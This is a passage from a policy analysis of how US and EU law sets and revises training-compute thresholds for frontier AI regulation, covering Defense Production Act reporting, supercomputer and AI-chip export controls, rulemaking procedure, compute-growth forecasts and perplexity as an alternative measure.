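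A court would probably (about 65%) have upheld the reporting duty, because section 705 gives the President wide discretion and the order required only information. The objection would have been much stronger against a duty to make models safer, which section 705 does not mention.

The choice of 10^26 had little effect on that argument. The Act contains no compute threshold, so the figure affected only how far the President used the power, not whether he had it. If section 705 covered reports on a model above 10^26 operations, it would also have covered reports on a model at 10^25. The Commerce Secretary could therefore have lowered the figure with much less legal risk than an agency faces when it tries to replace a number in a statute.

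BIS proposed a permanent rule on 11 September 2024. It would have required quarterly reports from companies that had carried out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The proposal kept the cluster limit at 10^20 operations per second but raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report.

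The comment period closed on 11 October, and BIS did not issue a final rule before the change of president. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148. A final rule would have stayed in force until BIS repealed it through another rulemaking, so the Biden administration lost some protection against reversal by leaving the placeholders in place for most of its remaining time. The revocation did not change section 705, so a later president could base a new order on that section.

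### A frontier order without a compute figure

Trump's order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, contains no compute figure. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is the text of the order, requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide when it becomes a "covered frontier model". Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for that definition.

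Unlike with a training-compute threshold, a developer cannot calculate its own status under this test. It has to ask the government, and the order provides a voluntary process for doing so. The NSA director can also change the threshold without publishing anything, so outsiders may not learn of the change.

Such secrecy would be very hard to defend if the order imposed penalties, but participation is voluntary. Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. The order therefore needs no equivalent of section 705, but it cannot compel a developer that declines to take part, a gap that the Congressional Research Service also identifies.

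The executive has used compulsory measures as well as voluntary ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Like an EU designation, that action applied to a single model.

### Supercomputers and the MTOPS limits

The longest American record of changing computing limits by rule comes from export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s, these controls rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This is a measure of speed, so it is closer to a chip's rating than to training compute.

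At the start of the 1990s, the United States classed any computer of at least 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. The Clinton administration raised that threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. In October 1995 it announced a new system, which took effect the following January and divided countries into four groups. Close allies could buy nearly any computer, while embargoed countries could buy almost none. The most disputed limits applied to the third group, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan. The table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to that group.

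| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 11 months. Presidents of both parties raised it, mainly because ordinary business computers kept reaching the old limits. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* attributes the Clinton administration's repeated changes to concern for the competitiveness of American computer makers.

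Congress tried to slow these increases in 1997, after news that the American company Silicon Graphics had sold computers to a Russian nuclear-weapons laboratory. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 required exporters to give the government ten days' notice before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the third group. If any of the reviewing agencies objected, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise that threshold, but the change took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it.

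Clinton raised the licensing limits in July 1999, but because of the wait, the notice requirement stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000. In the meantime, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer whose faster versions exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, and advertised it as a supercomputer that the government had classed as a weapon. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000.

Congress did not block any of the increases. To do so, it would have had to pass a law during the waiting period, which the President could have vetoed. The 1997 statute therefore gave legislators time and information but no veto, and under Chadha neither house could have held one alone. Congress in 1997 feared that increases would let more powerful machines leave the country, which was the opposite of the worry behind the FRONTIER Act's upward-only power.

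Raising the limit could not fix the MTOPS formula, which rated single machines. By the late 1990s, buyers could link many cheap computers into a cluster that did the work of a supercomputer, though no computer in it came near the limit. A limit low enough to cover those computers would also have covered millions of office computers. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years after the metric became obsolete.

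In April 2006, BIS replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". The new formula counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which scientific simulations need, and weights them by type of processor:

adjusted peak performance = sum over processors of (weight × 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. BIS set the initial limit for the third group at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. It had changed the numerical limit five times between 1999 and 2002 but took four more years to change the measure, partly because the United States coordinates its controls with other exporting countries, which had to agree on the formula.

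An agency with power over a training compute threshold could face the same problem if distillation or computing at the time of use makes training compute a poor guide. A new number may then help no more than another MTOPS increase did. BIS could replace its formula because export-control law lets it describe a controlled item in almost any technical terms, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise only the figures.

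### Chip limits from 2022 to 2025

BIS returned to computing limits on 7 October 2022, when it restricted sales of AI chips to China. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers it processes:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

BIS now calls this score "total processing performance" (TPP). The Nvidia A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers. The A100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but its score is the same.

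The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the A100's processing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could legally sell it in China without a licence.

In October 2023, BIS removed the data-exchange test and applied the controls to every data-centre chip that scored at least 4,800. It also added a test based on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that test, a company could have bought several small chips that each scored below 4,800 and used them together. BIS was applying a lesson from the clusters of the 1990s, but it changed the rule only after a year and a successful workaround.

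Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits, with a score of about 2,400 but very fast memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence anyway. BIS can use such letters to control a particular item without amending its rules, so no chipmaker can be sure that staying below a published limit will exempt a chip from licensing. The government reversed its position on the H20 three months later.

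### The 10^26 control on model weights

Five days before Biden left office, BIS published a rule that applied the 10^26 threshold to exports. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries by how much they could buy. It also added entry 4E091 to the control list, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

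The entry excluded models whose weights the developer had published. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, since foreign buyers could already download something better. The control would therefore have narrowed as open models improved, without any official amending the compute threshold. None of the AI safety laws with compute thresholds has a similar mechanism.

Most of the duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) formally rescinded it and noted that the government had never enforced it.

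The 10^26 control on weights therefore remained in the regulations for 18 months but had no practical effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that companies were unsure about parts of the rule that had written older guidance into the regulations. Announcing non-enforcement gave exporters immediate relief but could not settle which provisions were still law.

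### The rules of 2026

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS put the change into force on 15 January 2026, 38 days later. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

These figures determine how BIS treats a licence application, not whether an exporter needs a licence. The H200 still requires one. BIS now considers an application on its merits if the chip is below both limits and the exporter meets certain conditions. It still presumes that it will refuse an application for a chip above either limit.

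The H200 scores about 15,800 and AMD's MI325X about 20,900. BIS names both chips as examples, and it seems to have chosen 21,000 to include the MI325X. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, the B200, scores about 36,000. The limit therefore follows from a decision about which products could be sold, and the rule does not derive it from what Chinese users could do with a chip above 21,000.

BIS added conditions to limit the effect on American buyers. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and the exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must also confirm the chip's performance. These conditions are harder to apply than a single figure, but they let BIS control the total computing power exported as well as the quality of each chip.

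The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed a 13 April deadline in the rules on how chip manufacturers can show that their products fall outside the controls. The document making the change was scheduled for publication on 9 April.

The November rule addresses remote access. Chinese companies could previously train models on restricted chips by renting them in data centres outside China. BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, counted across data centres that operate as a unit.

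That is the combined score of about 760 H200 chips. Working with 16-bit numbers at full rated speed, they would perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second:

| Training compute | Time needed at the limit |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 5 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 4 years |

Real training runs are slower than this. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the limit and still rent enough computing power to train a model that reaches the EU's threshold, but not one that would be near the frontier when finished. The limit has much the same effect as a training-compute threshold of 10^26, but BIS can apply it to the owner of the chips without learning anything about the model.

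The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. It took effect on publication, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to the companies concerned have until about 17 February to obtain a licence.

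### Why export limits change quickly

BIS can act this fast because Congress, in section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempted it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires notice and comment. BIS explained in its January rule in the Federal Register that it need not publish a proposal, take comments or delay the effective date. When it does invite comments, as it did in November, the rule is already in force.

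The exemption also covers the provisions under which companies usually challenge regulations in court, so a company harmed by a chip limit cannot ask a judge to set it aside only because BIS explained it badly or ignored contrary evidence. The company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its statutory powers, but both claims are much harder to win.

The November rule might test the second kind of claim. Congress gave BIS power over the movement of "items", and BIS had long treated renting time on a foreign computer as a service rather than an export. The rule avoids part of this difficulty by requiring the licence for the chips. It goes further when a data centre already has its chips and later takes on Chinese customers, which BIS treats as an in-country transfer. That reading has some support, because the 2018 Act defines such a transfer to include a change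 in how someone uses an item. A challenger would have perhaps a 20% chance of success.

The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The 2018 Act makes the Commerce Secretary responsible for establishing the control list, in consultation with other departments. A court reviewing an ordinary regulation might ask whether Commerce had made the decision itself. A challenger to an export rule would probably have no way to raise the point, since Commerce formally issued the rule.

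Constitutional limits matter more for model weights than for chips. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects weights, because people cannot read them as they can read code. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided the strongest form of First Amendment challenge by not controlling published weights. A rule that stopped developers from publishing the weights of models trained above a compute threshold would face that challenge.

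Export-control law lets BIS control what leaves the country, what foreigners do with American technology and, in some cases, what foreign nationals learn inside the United States. More fundamentally, BIS cannot use it to make an American developer of frontier models publish a safety framework or report incidents at home. A president who wanted to impose those duties would need another statute, and the Defense Production Act authorizes only reporting requirements. The executive branch therefore has the most freedom to change a threshold quickly where the threshold does not determine who owes safety duties.

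### Congress and the chip limits

Congress is now close to setting one chip limit by statute. On 8 December 2026, congressional negotiators released a defence bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which would limit exports of chips and the machines that make them.

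*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS now blocks these sales only through a presumption that it will refuse a licence, which it could drop as quickly as it did for the H200. Under the bill, BIS could still tighten the limits below Blackwell or loosen them for older chips, but it could not permit Blackwell-class sales until the ban ended, whatever the President had agreed with China.

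A temporary ban avoids one weakness of permanent thresholds, which can soon restrict routine products, as the MTOPS limits did. The chips that count as advanced in 2026 will be ordinary in a few years. When the 18-month ban expires, Congress would have to decide whether it still made sense or leave the matter to BIS again.

The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The negotiated text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and would then go to both chambers for final votes (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). The three acts are not yet law, but their chances are good. Bloomberg expects Congress to approve the controls within days, and Faisal notes that Congress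 has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Supporters of tighter controls failed to pass the previous year's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. A few weeks after negotiators dropped the bill, BIS adopted a milder version by rule, requiring H200 exporters to certify that they would not delay American orders. BIS can also remove that requirement by rule.

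As introduced by Representative Brian Mast in December 2025, the AI Overwatch Act would mainly have let Congress review individual licences. The administration would have had to notify Congress before approving a sale of advanced chips to China, and Congress would have had 30 days to block it by joint resolution. Mast took this design from the law on arms sales.

Experience with arms sales suggests that such a power would seldom stop an export. A president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a sale need two-thirds of both chambers to block it. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. Under an outright ban, by contrast, the President would need a new law to make the sale.

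## The procedure and the evidence a new number needs

Congress exempted BIS from most of the ordinary rulemaking procedure, but an agency that sets a compute threshold for a safety law would normally have to follow that procedure. Suppose Congress enacts the FRONTIER Act in its present form. To raise the Act's threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would need to publish a proposal, answer comments, pass two White House reviews and give reasons that a court would accept.

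### From the proposal to the final rule

The Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to announce its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Courts also expect it to disclose the technical data behind the proposal, because people cannot usefully comment on figures they have not seen. Disclosure is difficult for a compute threshold because many developers keep their training compute secret. The Under Secretary could publish the number of models in each range and withhold the figure for each model.

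The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews significant rules before the agency proposes them and again before the agency finalizes them. A rule counts as significant if it affects the economy by at least $100 million a year or raises novel policy issues, so a new compute threshold would almost certainly qualify. Each review can take 90 days, sometimes longer.

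A January 2025 order from President Trump also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one. Raising a compute threshold would probably be exempt as deregulation, but lowering one would be exempt only if the agency could use the order's national security exception.

The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period, but agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days. The agency must then respond to significant comments. It may change the proposed figure, but only to one that commenters could have anticipated. If the Under Secretary proposed 10^27 and invited comments on any figure from 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27, the final rule could use any figure in that range. A jump to 10^28 would probably require a new proposal.

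The table estimates how long a narrow rule would take. Only the last delay comes from the FRONTIER Act.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Collecting evidence and drafting the proposal | 3 to 6 months |
| White House review of the proposal | 1 to 3 months |
| Public comment | 1 to 2 months |
| Answering comments and drafting the final rule | 3 to 6 months |
| White House review of the final rule | 1 to 3 months |
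| Delay before the rule takes effect | 6 months |
| Total | 15 to 26 months |

Many rules take longer. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports agency estimates ranging from six months to more than four years. The average is 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. A small change to a definition may be quicker.

### The wait before a rule takes effect

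Without the FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay, an increase could take effect much sooner. A new rule normally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication, but the Administrative Procedure Act waives this for rules that relieve a restriction, as a higher threshold would. The main exception is that the Congressional Review Act of 1996 generally delays major rules, including those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, by 60 days.

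That Act also requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, which can cancel a rule by joint resolution. The Senate can pass the resolution by simple majority because senators usually can't filibuster it. The president can veto it, however, so the procedure works mainly against rules issued under a previous administration. Congress cancelled one rule this way before 2017. It cancelled 16 more in 2017 and 2018.

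If an agency sends a rule to Congress near the end of a session, Congress gets a new chance to cancel it in the next session. If an Under Secretary raised the threshold in late 2028, the Congress and president elected that November could therefore cancel the change.

Cancellation can also restrict later changes, because the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" without a new law. If Congress cancelled an increase to 10^27, it would be unclear whether the agency could still adopt 5 × 10^26. The Act limits court review of such questions, so a cautious agency might leave the threshold at 10^26 for years.

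### The "good cause" shortcut

An agency may skip notice and comment if it has "good cause" to find the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite Riverbend Farms (1992) as an example, in which a federal appeals court considered weekly limits on crop sales. The agency could not predict the weather and the market far enough ahead to give 30 days' notice.

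Courts are less willing to let an agency skip public comment when it mainly wants to help a company. In Mack Trucks v. EPA (2012), the EPA had issued a rule without taking comments that let the engine maker Navistar pay penalties and keep selling diesel engines that exceeded a pollution limit. The agency skipped comments because Navistar would otherwise have had to stop selling the engines. Navistar's competitors sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rule because one manufacturer's difficulties did not amount to an emergency.

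An agency that raised a compute threshold to spare developers another year of compliance costs would have a similarly weak case for using the shortcut. It would have a stronger case for lowering the threshold immediately if tests showed that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help amateurs make a biological weapon. But the FRONTIER Act does not allow reductions, so the Under Secretary could not use the shortcut where the argument for it is strongest.

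Congress can avoid this dispute by authorising interim final rules, which take effect before the agency considers comments. The agency can correct a mistake later, although developers may already have changed their plans.

### What would make a new number arbitrary

Courts must set aside agency rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). The federal road-safety agency required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, then withdrew the requirement because most manufacturers planned to fit belts that owners could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone.

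Under State Farm, a rule is arbitrary if the agency relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem or gives reasons that contradict the evidence. The same test applies when an agency removes duties, so the Under Secretary could not defend a weak explanation by arguing that raising the threshold only benefits developers.

Courts accept that any numerical line is partly a matter of judgement, so the agency does not have to prove that 10^27 is better than 9 × 10^26. They are especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge. The agency also does not have to show that its new policy is better than the old one. In FCC v. Fox (2009), the Supreme Court required only that an agency acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, with a fuller explanation if the new facts contradict its earlier findings.

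Even so, courts sometimes reject a number. Congress had told the FCC to set a reasonable limit on the size of cable companies, and the agency chose 30% of subscribers, based on its calculation of how much of the market a new channel needed to reach to survive. In Comcast v. FCC (2009), a federal appeals court struck down the limit because the FCC had failed to account properly for competition from satellite television.

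A compute threshold could fail for the same reason. If the Under Secretary started with data from early 2027 and published a final rule in late 2028, the evidence might omit a new training method that had changed what smaller models could do. The rule would also be vulnerable if it ignored algorithmic efficiency, which the FRONTIER Act lists as a factor, or if the agency did not respond to commenters who identified a dangerous model at 5 × 10^26 operations.

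The agency's reasons must also match the statute's purpose. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones, so growth at the frontier is a reason to raise its threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether models present catastrophic risk. A model does not become safer because other developers have trained larger ones, so an increase justified only by the growth of training runs would probably (about 75%) fail in court. The Under Secretary would need evidence that models between the old and new thresholds do not present that risk.

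### What the Commission's outside experts recommend

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published outside experts' advice on choosing a compute threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends aiming the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The experts think a threshold works better for this than for tracking a fixed level of capability, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute.

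They suggest raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think 10^25 covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator could not examine them all properly. Their forecasts for the number of models above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to be much use to a regulator planning its staffing, but it shows the danger of setting a threshold and not revising it.

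The experts compare three ways to keep the threshold current. One is an automatic link, which could set the threshold at one tenth of the largest known training run. Updates would not need a new decision, but developers could not be sure of the threshold when planning a model, and a leading company could influence it by choosing what to disclose. The threshold would also rise as training runs grew, even if better algorithms were making smaller models more capable.

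The largest run is already hard to identify. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and one tenth of that would give a threshold of 5 × 10^25. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the largest runs have since grown fivefold a year, they now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would give a threshold of 5 × 10^26. The threshold therefore differs by a factor of ten depending on whether the regulator uses disclosed runs or the trend.

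Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a US federal regulation may adopt an outside technical standard only in a specified version, so an agency could not bind developers to whatever figure Epoch publishes next. The agency could instead write a formula into its rule and supply the inputs itself, if the statute allowed it.

Reviews at fixed intervals are more predictable, and the regulator can consult industry and technical experts each time. But a developer can schedule a training run around them, and a breakthrough may come just after a review ends. Continuous assessment by an expert body lets the regulator respond sooner and build its own knowledge, but it needs more permanent staff and gives developers less certainty.

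Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment. They would add reviews twice a year and published forecasts of where the threshold is likely to go, because training runs typically last two to six months. This is a sensible way to gather evidence, but neither the EU nor the United States could adopt a new threshold at every review, because an EU delegated act takes at least six months and the American procedure takes more than twice as long.

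### How far the number would have to move

Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The newest data, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November), support the upper end of that range for the largest language models. Epoch AI estimates that these models' training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

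To keep a threshold in the same position relative to the largest models, a regulator would multiply it by the growth since the last change:

new threshold = old threshold × (annual growth)^years

The table applies the formula to the FRONTIER Act's two-year review interval, starting from 10^26 operations.

| Annual growth | Growth over two years | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 13-fold | 1.3 × 10^27 |
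| 4-fold | 16-fold | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 5-fold | 25-fold | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 |

The range in the Joint Research Centre study thus implies a threshold of 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years, so an increase to 10^27 would be too small. With six-month reviews, each increase would be only about twofold, and a mistaken forecast would do less damage.

The first row allows for a possible slowdown. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers may reach that limit around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing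 only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs cannot keep outpacing that growth without taking a larger share of the world's chips.

If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would be about seven times larger after a 15-month rulemaking and 33 times larger after a 26-month one. The Under Secretary would therefore have to set a threshold that suits the date the rule takes effect, and explain the forecast behind it.

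Keeping a threshold in the same position relative to the largest models is worthwhile only if the original position made sense. In October 2023, Biden's threshold of 10^26 FLOP was nearly five times the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A regulator that preserved that ratio would always set the threshold above the largest model, and so would never regulate anyone.

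### How many models each number covers

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be above that level. The list appears to end around mid-2025, so the current total is certainly higher. Epoch gives compute estimates for 25 of the 33 models, and only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. Raising the EU threshold tenfold at that time would therefore have left between two and ten of the 33 subject to the presumption.

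That is at or below the low end of the experts' target of 10 to 20, but the number above 10^26 was expected to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the following counts:

| Date | Slow growth | Median | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median projection for 2026 was ten models, so a threshold of 10^26 would have met the target for about a year before covering too many models again. These projections count only notable models with their own large training runs. A law that treated each modified version as a separate model would cover more.

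The estimates behind such counts are often rough. When a developer does not disclose enough information, Epoch infers training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed it above the EU threshold.

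This is good enough to show a general trend, but an agency setting a precise threshold should use figures from developers. Erben and colleagues recommend making developers report two estimates, one from the model's size and training data and the other from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Chips training language models typically run at 20% to 60% of their peak speed. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the chips would need about 67 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that the model's size and data imply. If a developer reported a run half as long on the same chips, the two estimates would disagree, and the regulator could ask why.

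### The evidence for a lower number

At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a regulator would have to lower a 10^26 threshold to about 1.6 × 10^25 after two years to keep covering the same level of capability. It would have to raise the threshold to 2.5 × 10^27 to keep the same relative position. Accurate data could support either number, though they differ by a factor of almost 160, so the regulator would have to decide what the threshold is for before it could use the data to choose between them.

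The efficiency estimate is also less certain than the growth rate. Erben and colleagues note that testing algorithms at the scale of the largest models is too expensive for most researchers, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. Regulators could lower the threshold to match a gradual trend that does not exist.

A lower threshold also covers old models that were trained inefficiently. A threshold of 1.6 × 10^25 would include the original GPT-4 from 2023, although newer models have far surpassed GPT-4. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator might have to exclude models developed before a certain date, and they would use other regulatory tools before lowering the threshold. The EU could designate an unusually capable model individually, but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent provision.

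Distillation makes this gap more serious. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model in cyber tests performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. That comparison does not show how much compute the open model used or whether its developer distilled it from another model, but it suggests that a dangerous ability could reach freely downloadable models well before an American agency finished a rule about it.

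The computation a model uses when it runs is a more fundamental problem. A model can produce better answers by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and selecting the best one. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that existing thresholds do not account at all for these gains or for those from software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

Longer reasoning is also becoming much cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the performance level. A model that was too expensive to run for days in 2025 might therefore be affordable for many users a year or two later, even though its training compute has not changed.

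Lowering the threshold does little to solve this. A regulator cannot know before training how long users will let a model reason, and the same model may be harmless in a brief conversation but dangerous after thousands of attempts at a task. Ansari would keep training compute as an initial screen and add controls on how developers and cloud companies provide models. This approach is better, though many of those controls do not work once someone has downloaded a model. The United States would also need new legislation to adopt it, since the power to change a threshold does not let an agency regulate use.

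*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that capability is itself only a proxy for risk, so a compute threshold can lose its connection to the harm it is meant to prevent. Developers also have a reason to design models that stay just below the threshold. The paper suggests that parameter count and dataset size could serve as backup measures, but a developer that relies on distillation or longer reasoning can keep those low too.

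### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that would reflect better algorithms as well as more compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the one that actually follows:

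loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight. If better training raises the probability to one in four, perplexity falls to four. A developer could achieve this drop with either more compute or a better algorithm.

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, measured on the company's code, even though they help competitors judge its progress. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on developers on 30 November to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, with adequate safeguards in place before anyone passes each limit. Perplexity would help determine when a model had reached a limit. These limits on development would be voluntary, whereas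 a statutory compute threshold determines who has legal duties.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. A researcher he quotes from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, prefers perplexity to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December, giving the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, developers can easily manipulate it, and it would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and does not affect the measurement.

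The second and third objections are particularly serious for a legal threshold. A developer trying to stay outside the regulated class would want its model to look worse at prediction. If the regulator tested on code, the developer could leave code out of pre-training and teach the model to program later. A compute threshold is harder to evade this way, because the laws in the EU and the American states also count the later training.

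A regulator would also need a shared test text that no developer had trained on, and a way to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. Developers might still know their likely status in advance, because they can forecast loss from smaller training runs. But a cloud company could not check a model's loss from chip use, as it can with training compute.

Perplexity would be more useful as evidence for adjusting a compute threshold. If new models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations predicted text as well as older ones trained with 10^26, a regulator would have direct evidence of how much training efficiency had improved. It would still need tests of dangerous capabilities to decide whether safety duties should apply to those models.

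## Arguments for and against letting regulators set the number

The usual argument for letting an agency set a compute threshold has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The right number depends on facts that change within months.
2. Legislatures cannot act within months.
3. Agencies can learn the facts.
4. Therefore, agencies should set the number.

Opponents reply that the number decides which companies the law binds, and that elected legislators should make that choice.

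### Who favours an adjustable threshold

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed one of the broadest delegations in its *Model Legislation* (2025), a draft federal law that would require permits for advanced AI, based on independent private audits. The draft would give an administrator "full power" to make rules, including rules that "update or modify" the technical thresholds in its definitions. The stated aim is to keep protecting against major security risks as algorithms improve. This points mainly towards lower thresholds, because the aim does not include releasing harmless models from the law.

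Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with the private sector.

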